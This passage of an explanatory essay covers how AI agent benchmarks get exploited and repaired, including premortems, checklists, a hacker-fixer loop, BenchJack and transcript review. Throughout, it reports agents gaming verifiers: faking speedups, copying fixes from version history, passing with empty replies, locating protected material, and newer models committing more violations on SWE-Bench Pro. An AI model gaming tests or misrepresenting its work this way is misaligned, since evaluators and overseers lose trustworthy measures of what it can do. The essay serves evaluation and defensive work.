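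Later experiments have had mixed results on whether warnings help. Chrysikou and Weisberg found in 2005 that telling people to avoid an example's bad features eliminated the effect. In *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (2013), Howard, Maier and colleagues gave three of the 1991 problems to 12 teams of master's students. Teams that had been taught about design fixation copied fewer elements of the examples than the control group did (*p* = 0.025). This is encouraging, but 12 teams are too few to show how much such teaching would help.

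Benchmark designers have a harder problem than the people in these experiments. The coffee cup instructions specified which features were unacceptable, but a designer who copies an existing benchmark's general method gets no warning about its unknown flaws, and so has no particular reason to question the faulty part.

However, fixation may not explain the leftover history in SWE-Bench Pro. Copying a project and returning it to an earlier state is an obvious way to recreate an old bug, and two teams could easily choose it independently. Researchers could test this by asking two groups of engineers to build the same environment and showing only one group an existing version with a known gap. If the gap appeared about equally often in both groups, the example would not be the cause.

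### When shared code is worth the risk

When tasks share test code, one good repair can protect all of them. All 100 tasks at the first level of KernelBench use the same verifier, so a solver who could interfere with its timer could fake a huge speedup on any of them. Zhong and colleagues had AI agents repair the verifier separately for each task and share their repairs. The final version for the first task contained code from 13 other tasks and none written for the first task itself. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, by contrast, the maintainers had to revise 28 tasks, and many of the faults were specific to one task.

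A common structure also makes testing easier. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds known openings to Terminal-Bench 2.1, such as a hidden solution or readable tests, and records whether an agent uses them. Because the tasks have a similar layout, its designers could build each opening in a general form and try it across many tasks. The method detects only the use of planted openings, so it measures agents' behaviour better than it measures the benchmark's security.

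A simple calculation shows what designers gain and lose by sharing a verifier. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and every verifier has a 10% chance of containing a gap:

| Design | Average number of exploitable tasks | Chance that no task is exploitable | Chance that every task is exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent verifiers | 10 | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| One shared verifier | 10 | 90% | 10% |

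On average, sharing makes no difference here. It helps if the shared verifier is less likely to have a gap than a separate one would be, which is plausible because designers can check it more thoroughly. A team with 200 hours for checking could spend two hours on each of 100 verifiers or all 200 hours on one shared verifier. But the benefit disappears if the team treats the shared code as finished and spends those hours writing more tasks.

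A gap that affects every task can also be easier to notice. If an agent starts using it everywhere, the agent's score may rise as abruptly as Poolside's did, whereas exploits on ten of 100 tasks could pass for a modest improvement. A gap is harder to detect from the score when agents use it only occasionally, as Claude Opus 4.8 did with the version history.

If every task runs the same maintained copy of shared code, one repair reaches them all, but if each team saves its own copy, someone has to find and repair every one, as happened with SWE-bench's version history. Fixed copies do keep scores comparable over time. A benchmark can get some of both benefits by numbering its versions, announcing security repairs and requiring new results to use the latest version.

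A bad repair to shared test code can spread as easily as a good one. When Zhong and colleagues' agents hardened KernelBench, they blocked a legitimate programming method along with the exploits, because they checked their repairs only against the reference solution. Any change to shared code therefore needs testing against several legitimate solutions as well as known exploits. Wang and colleagues also found that patches could not fix the weaknesses of some shared designs, such as running the agent and the scoring in the same process.

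Test code is most worth sharing when it does the same job for every task, such as keeping the agent away from the scoring system. Zhong and colleagues told their repair agents to share only fixes that didn't depend on a particular task. Code that decides what counts as success is harder to share, because a test that works for a sorting program may be useless for a web server. A designer who inherits that part of a verifier still has to check whether its assumptions hold for the new task.

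## What happens when someone sets out to break the task

A designer can test a verifier's assumptions by trying to break them. Several teams have done this, and their results help separate two explanations for missed exploits. If designers miss exploits mainly because they don't look, a serious attempt should find many quickly, and repairs should leave few behind. If there are too many possible routes, even a determined search should leave many open.

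If an attacker quickly finds an exploit that the designer never tried, that is good evidence of neglect, but an exploit that survives repair is harder to interpret. There may have been too many gaps to close, but the repair may also have been poor, or the task's basic design may have made a good repair impossible.

### Imagining that the task has already failed

In a premortem, team members assume their project has already failed and write down reasons why. A task designer could similarly assume that an agent has earned full marks without doing the work, then explain how. This addresses the habit of checking only that a task works, because the designer starts by assuming an exploit exists.

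*Performing a Project Premortem*, by the method's inventor, Klein, cites a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington on "prospective hindsight", or imagining that a future event has already happened, and says it improved people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%. But *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, points out that the experiment didn't assess how good the reasons were. People gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined an event as certain than when they imagined it as possible. A designer who would normally list 10 exploits might therefore list 13, but the extra three might not work.

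The review also describes a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff that did assess quality. They gave teams of experienced managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Expert judges rated more risks as both creative and plausible from the premortem teams than from the teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams also found more of the rare, serious problems that had gone unnoticed in the real project on which the exercise was based. Those problems are more like exploits than ordinary project risks are.

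A premortem can also leave people too confident. In a 2010 study by Veinott and colleagues, doing a premortem lowered students' confidence in a plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. But after the students proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. A designer who has blocked five imagined exploits might feel similarly reassured, whether or not those five were the important ones.

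People may also fail to act on the problems they find. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams that listed an average of 17.8 reasons their games might fail. Excessive complexity was a common reason, yet few teams simplified their designs. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) found that people tended to blame imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. A designer might likewise blame a dishonest model and leave the verifier unchanged.

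### Checklists of known flaws

Checklists address a different failure, forgetting types of exploit that others have already recorded. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which the team compiled from a study of 17 widely used benchmarks, problems others had reported, and their own experience of building benchmarks. The checklist has 43 items, according to the team's summary, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. They cover issues such as whether the agent can access the correct answers, whether data remain from an earlier task, and whether an agent could pass by guessing.

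The team applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found shortcuts or impossible tasks in seven. Because that count includes benchmarks with impossible tasks, it isn't the number with exploits. Seven of the ten also had scoring that didn't reliably show whether an agent had succeeded.

Some of the flaws were simple. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, some customers make requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The verifier also passed an agent that gave only empty replies, presumably because that agent made no forbidden changes. This agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. Following Weimer's advice to try an empty program would have taken minutes, so the large number of possible routes can't explain why the designers missed this one.

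KernelBench had a less obvious flaw. Its tests covered too narrow a range of inputs, so they overstated agents' ability to write correct programs by 31 percentage points. Suppose a program should replace negative numbers with zero and leave other numbers alone. A test that uses only negative numbers will also accept a program that always returns zero.

When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, the cybersecurity benchmark, they reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. This is good evidence that looking for known flaws helps. It is weaker evidence that the checklist helps find unknown flaws, because the ten benchmarks in the main assessment came from the 17 that the team had studied to write it.

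Wang and colleagues turned their eight classes of flaw into a similar list of 30 yes-or-no questions. They checked that the classes covered every past case they had reviewed, but they had derived the classes from those cases, so this doesn't show that the classes will cover new ones. In the final group of questions, they ask designers to attack the benchmark before release, which could reveal flaws that the other questions miss.

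### Attack, patch and check

Automated attackers address the search asymmetry, because they can make many more attempts than a designer. They also avoid the problem with cooperative pilot testers, since their job is to cheat. Zhong and colleagues combined an automated attacker with automated repair in what they call a hacker-fixer loop. An AI agent first tries to solve the task honestly, and the team drops the task if the agent fails four times. Each round then has three steps:

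1. **Attack.** A "hacker" agent tries to pass without doing the work. It has up to three attempts, and the later ones can draw on summaries of the earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop ends and the team treats the task as robust against that attacker.
2. **Patch.** A "fixer" agent receives the successful attack and the verifier's code, then changes the tests or the environment to block the attack. It can instead decide that the attack was really a legitimate solution.
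3. **Check.** A "solver" attempts the patched task honestly. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong.

GenProg's sorting test shows how this might work. The hacker submits a program that returns an empty list, so the fixer requires the output to be as long as the input. A program that really sorts still passes, so the fixer keeps the patch. In the next round, the hacker submits a program that turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1, and the fixer requires the output to contain the original items. The first patch makes the second gap easier to find, because the hacker can no longer use the easiest exploit.

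The loop ran for up to ten rounds of attacks per task, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. The hacker could read the verifier's code in the earlier rounds, and fixers could share general repairs across tasks. The team then tested the repaired verifiers with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which couldn't see them. It received a description of an already published exploit in some attacks and no help in others.

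| Attempts that passed | KernelBench before | KernelBench after | Terminal-Bench before | Terminal-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks based on published exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Unaided attacks by the stronger model | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Honest attempts | 98% | 98% | 76% | 65% |

Before the repairs, at least one of three unaided attacks succeeded on 56% of the 77 Terminal-Bench tasks tested. After the repairs, the figure was 30%. More attempts would probably have raised both figures.

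The zeros for KernelBench show that the repairs stopped all the attacks in the test, but they don't rule out other exploits. Zhong and colleagues collected the test attacks once and rescored them against each version of the verifier. The attackers received no feedback, unlike a system in training, which can adjust to whatever earns a reward. The loop's own attackers, who could read the code, were still finding new exploits when the run ended.

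The final KernelBench verifier at first rejected every honest attempt in the test, because the team had checked patches only against the reference solution. The team then showed the fixer one of the rejected solutions, and the fixer relaxed two defences. This restored the honest pass rate to 98% without letting any of the test attacks back in. The same change to the fifth-round verifier also restored honest solutions, but it let through 61% of the unaided attacks. A verifier can block attacks by rejecting honest work too, so a low attack rate is meaningless without the pass rate for honest attempts.

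On Terminal-Bench, the solver was an AI agent, but one solver's success shows only that a repaired task accepts one honest approach. The repaired tasks still rejected about one in seven of the honest solutions that would have passed before. In one task, agents had to debug a statistical model, and the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation. This blocked faked results but also rejected solutions that used regularisation, a standard way to keep a model from fitting its data too closely.

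The whole project cost about $5,000 in model fees, not counting the graphics processors used for KernelBench. That is less than $30 for each of the 177 tasks, while a training task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Expense is therefore a poor reason to skip automated attacks today, but designers couldn't have run the same loop before such capable agents existed.

### Why Terminal-Bench was harder to repair

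KernelBench uses the same verifier for all 100 tasks. It compiles a program, compares its output with the correct output and measures its speed, so fixing a flaw found by attacking one task could protect them all. Terminal-Bench tasks range from debugging to configuring servers and have their own tests, so designers can reuse only some of the fixes from one task in others.

KernelBench was hard to repair despite its small verifier. When the hacker couldn't read the code and tasks didn't share repairs, 52% of the attacks based on published exploits still worked, not far below the original 62%. Sharing repairs cut this to 6%, and letting the hacker read the code cut it to 2% even without sharing. The same model could find most of the important gaps once it had better information or more attempts to learn from. This suggests that the gaps on KernelBench had survived mainly because nobody had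 searched for them well enough, not because there were too many to find.

Terminal-Bench agents control most of the computer on which the tests later run. The experiment's eight published exploits all broke the assumption that the programs and files the verifier relied on were genuine. All eight still worked on some tasks after the repairs, with success rates from 15% to 73%. Because the exploits all broke the same assumption, these failures don't show that the space of exploits was too large to search. Moving the verifier to a separate container, as Terminal-Bench later did, addresses that assumption more directly than patching each task.

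Other gaps in Terminal-Bench are specific to individual tasks, so each has to be closed separately. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the container, this leaves the same visible result as ordinary deletion, so no test there can show whether the agent overwrote the file first. A more thorough search would reveal this problem, but fixing it would require a different test environment.

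The difference between the two benchmarks therefore doesn't show how much of the problem comes from neglect and how much from the number of possible routes. The loop stopped more than half of the unaided attacks on Terminal-Bench, so neglect mattered there too. The remaining attacks may have used exploits that the hacker never found, or ones that the fixer couldn't block. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give the fixer every known exploit at the start and count how many it blocks.

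Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack to test whether repairs last. After the first attacks, they had an AI coding agent patch the benchmarks, and the patches stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when they ran BenchJack again, they found that only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and that SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Repeating only the original exploits would have made the patches look much more effective than they were.

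The benchmarks that stayed protected kept the agent more separate from the scoring. Wang and colleagues chose four of them for further rounds: AgentBench, SWE-Bench Pro, the web-browsing benchmark WebArena and the desktop-computing benchmark OSWorld. After three rounds, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks in each, and none in WebArena or OSWorld. These results are encouraging, but the team chose benchmarks that had already responded well to repair, and didn't include in the main results how many honest solutions the repaired versions accept.

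### Reading attempts that passed

Premortems, checklists and automated attacks all require someone to think of an exploit or search for one. Transcripts, the records of ordinary runs, show exploits that agents found, even if no designer could have imagined them. Reading transcripts therefore helps most when the designer's mistake was an assumption they didn't know they had made.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which several AI models review each transcript. Each reviewer receives the original score, the intended solution, and a list of known cheating risks for the benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count and an "other" category for anything not listed. It reports its confidence from 1 to 10 and points to the relevant messages, and the system combines the reviewers' scores.

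In early versions, CAISI deliberately used "overzealous" reviewers that might, for example, flag every successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then checked the flagged cases and refined the rules. A reviewer can use the reference solution in this way to find routes that a designer with that solution in mind may overlook.

A person who reads only a few transcripts, or does only a few pilot runs, can easily miss rare exploits. AI reviewers can read every transcript, but they can't identify a gap that no agent used. Reviewers also need to check how an agent reached its answer. An agent that copies the official fix from a project's version history may submit exactly the reference solution, so comparing final answers would reveal nothing wrong.

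Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used a similar method to audit 3,810 passing attempts across five sets of tasks. They call a pass "unearned" if it doesn't reflect a real solution, and count it as a violation only if there is evidence that the agent deliberately exploited the task. In one unearned pass, an agent retrieved only the opening of a web article but claimed that the article directly supported its answer. The verifier should have rejected this work, but there was too little evidence that the agent had targeted the verifier's weakness to count the pass as a violation.

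These judgements are somewhat uncertain. Two of the researchers independently classified 39 attempts and agreed on 31. The AI system classified all 31 the same way they did, but those were the clearer cases, so this doesn't show how well it handles disputed ones.

The team then repaired three tasks as case studies. In the first, an agent had found the fix in the project's version history. One of the task's settings also showed where to find the fix, but the harness never used that setting, so changing it would have had no effect. The team had to change the environment the agent received.

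In the second, three models were supposed to work out the structure of an industrial robot themselves, but each found a description of it online, in a different place. Blocking one address would have left the others available, so the researchers blocked all external network access. Each model then made three new attempts. Only one of the nine succeeded, and it did so honestly. The task was still solvable, but much harder than the original scores had suggested.

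Blocking the network can also prevent legitimate work. CAISI runs its coding evaluations fully offline but lets agents in cybersecurity evaluations install software and visit approved websites, because they have legitimate uses for both.

The third repair blocked access to protected material through the version history, and repeating the original agent's steps no longer retrieved anything. But one of seven new attempts found another copy elsewhere in the environment. After the researchers removed it, no attempt in a new trial with two models reached the protected material, though the trial was too small to rule out another copy.

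### Blind spots and newer models

An automated attacker can miss the same exploits as the system that repairs the task. The hacker, fixer and solver for Terminal-Bench all used the same model, and BenchJack and its repair agent both ran on Anthropic's Claude Code. On Terminal-Bench, the repairs made the stronger model's own attacks less than half as successful, but reduced the success of attacks that used exploits found by people by only about a fifth. This fits Zhong and colleagues' view that people made creative leaps that current agents miss, though the human exploits may also have been harder to block.

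Zhong and colleagues argue that shared blind spots matter less when the attacker and the agent being tested belong to the same generation, because both tend to find the same exploits. This makes sense if a developer attacks a training task with the model it is about to train. This approach gives less protection to a public benchmark that people will use for years, unless its maintainers keep updating the attacker.

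A weaker attacker can help protect against stronger ones. Gemini 3 Flash's repairs to KernelBench also stopped all the test attacks by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had succeeded 61% of the time without hints. Unlike Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Flash could read the verifier, so its repairs might not withstand a stronger model that could read it too.

Newer models have often exploited tasks that older ones solved without cheating. Luo and colleagues compared models on SWE-Bench Pro tasks that both had passed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 committed a violation on 25 of 49 tasks where the older Opus 4.7 did not, and the reverse happened only once. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol committed a violation on 70 of 104 tasks where the older GPT-5.1 did not, and the reverse again happened once. But most of the newly exploited weaknesses fit the researchers' existing categories, so a checklist based on past cases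 may stay useful even as models find more places where it applies.

The trend then reversed, and the violation rate on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 73% for Fable 5 to 11% for Fable 5.1, and from 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues don't attribute this to better alignment, because the models may have had different access to the internet and the version history. But if access was the same, the newest models may have left the gaps unexploited, so their transcripts wouldn't show what needed repair.
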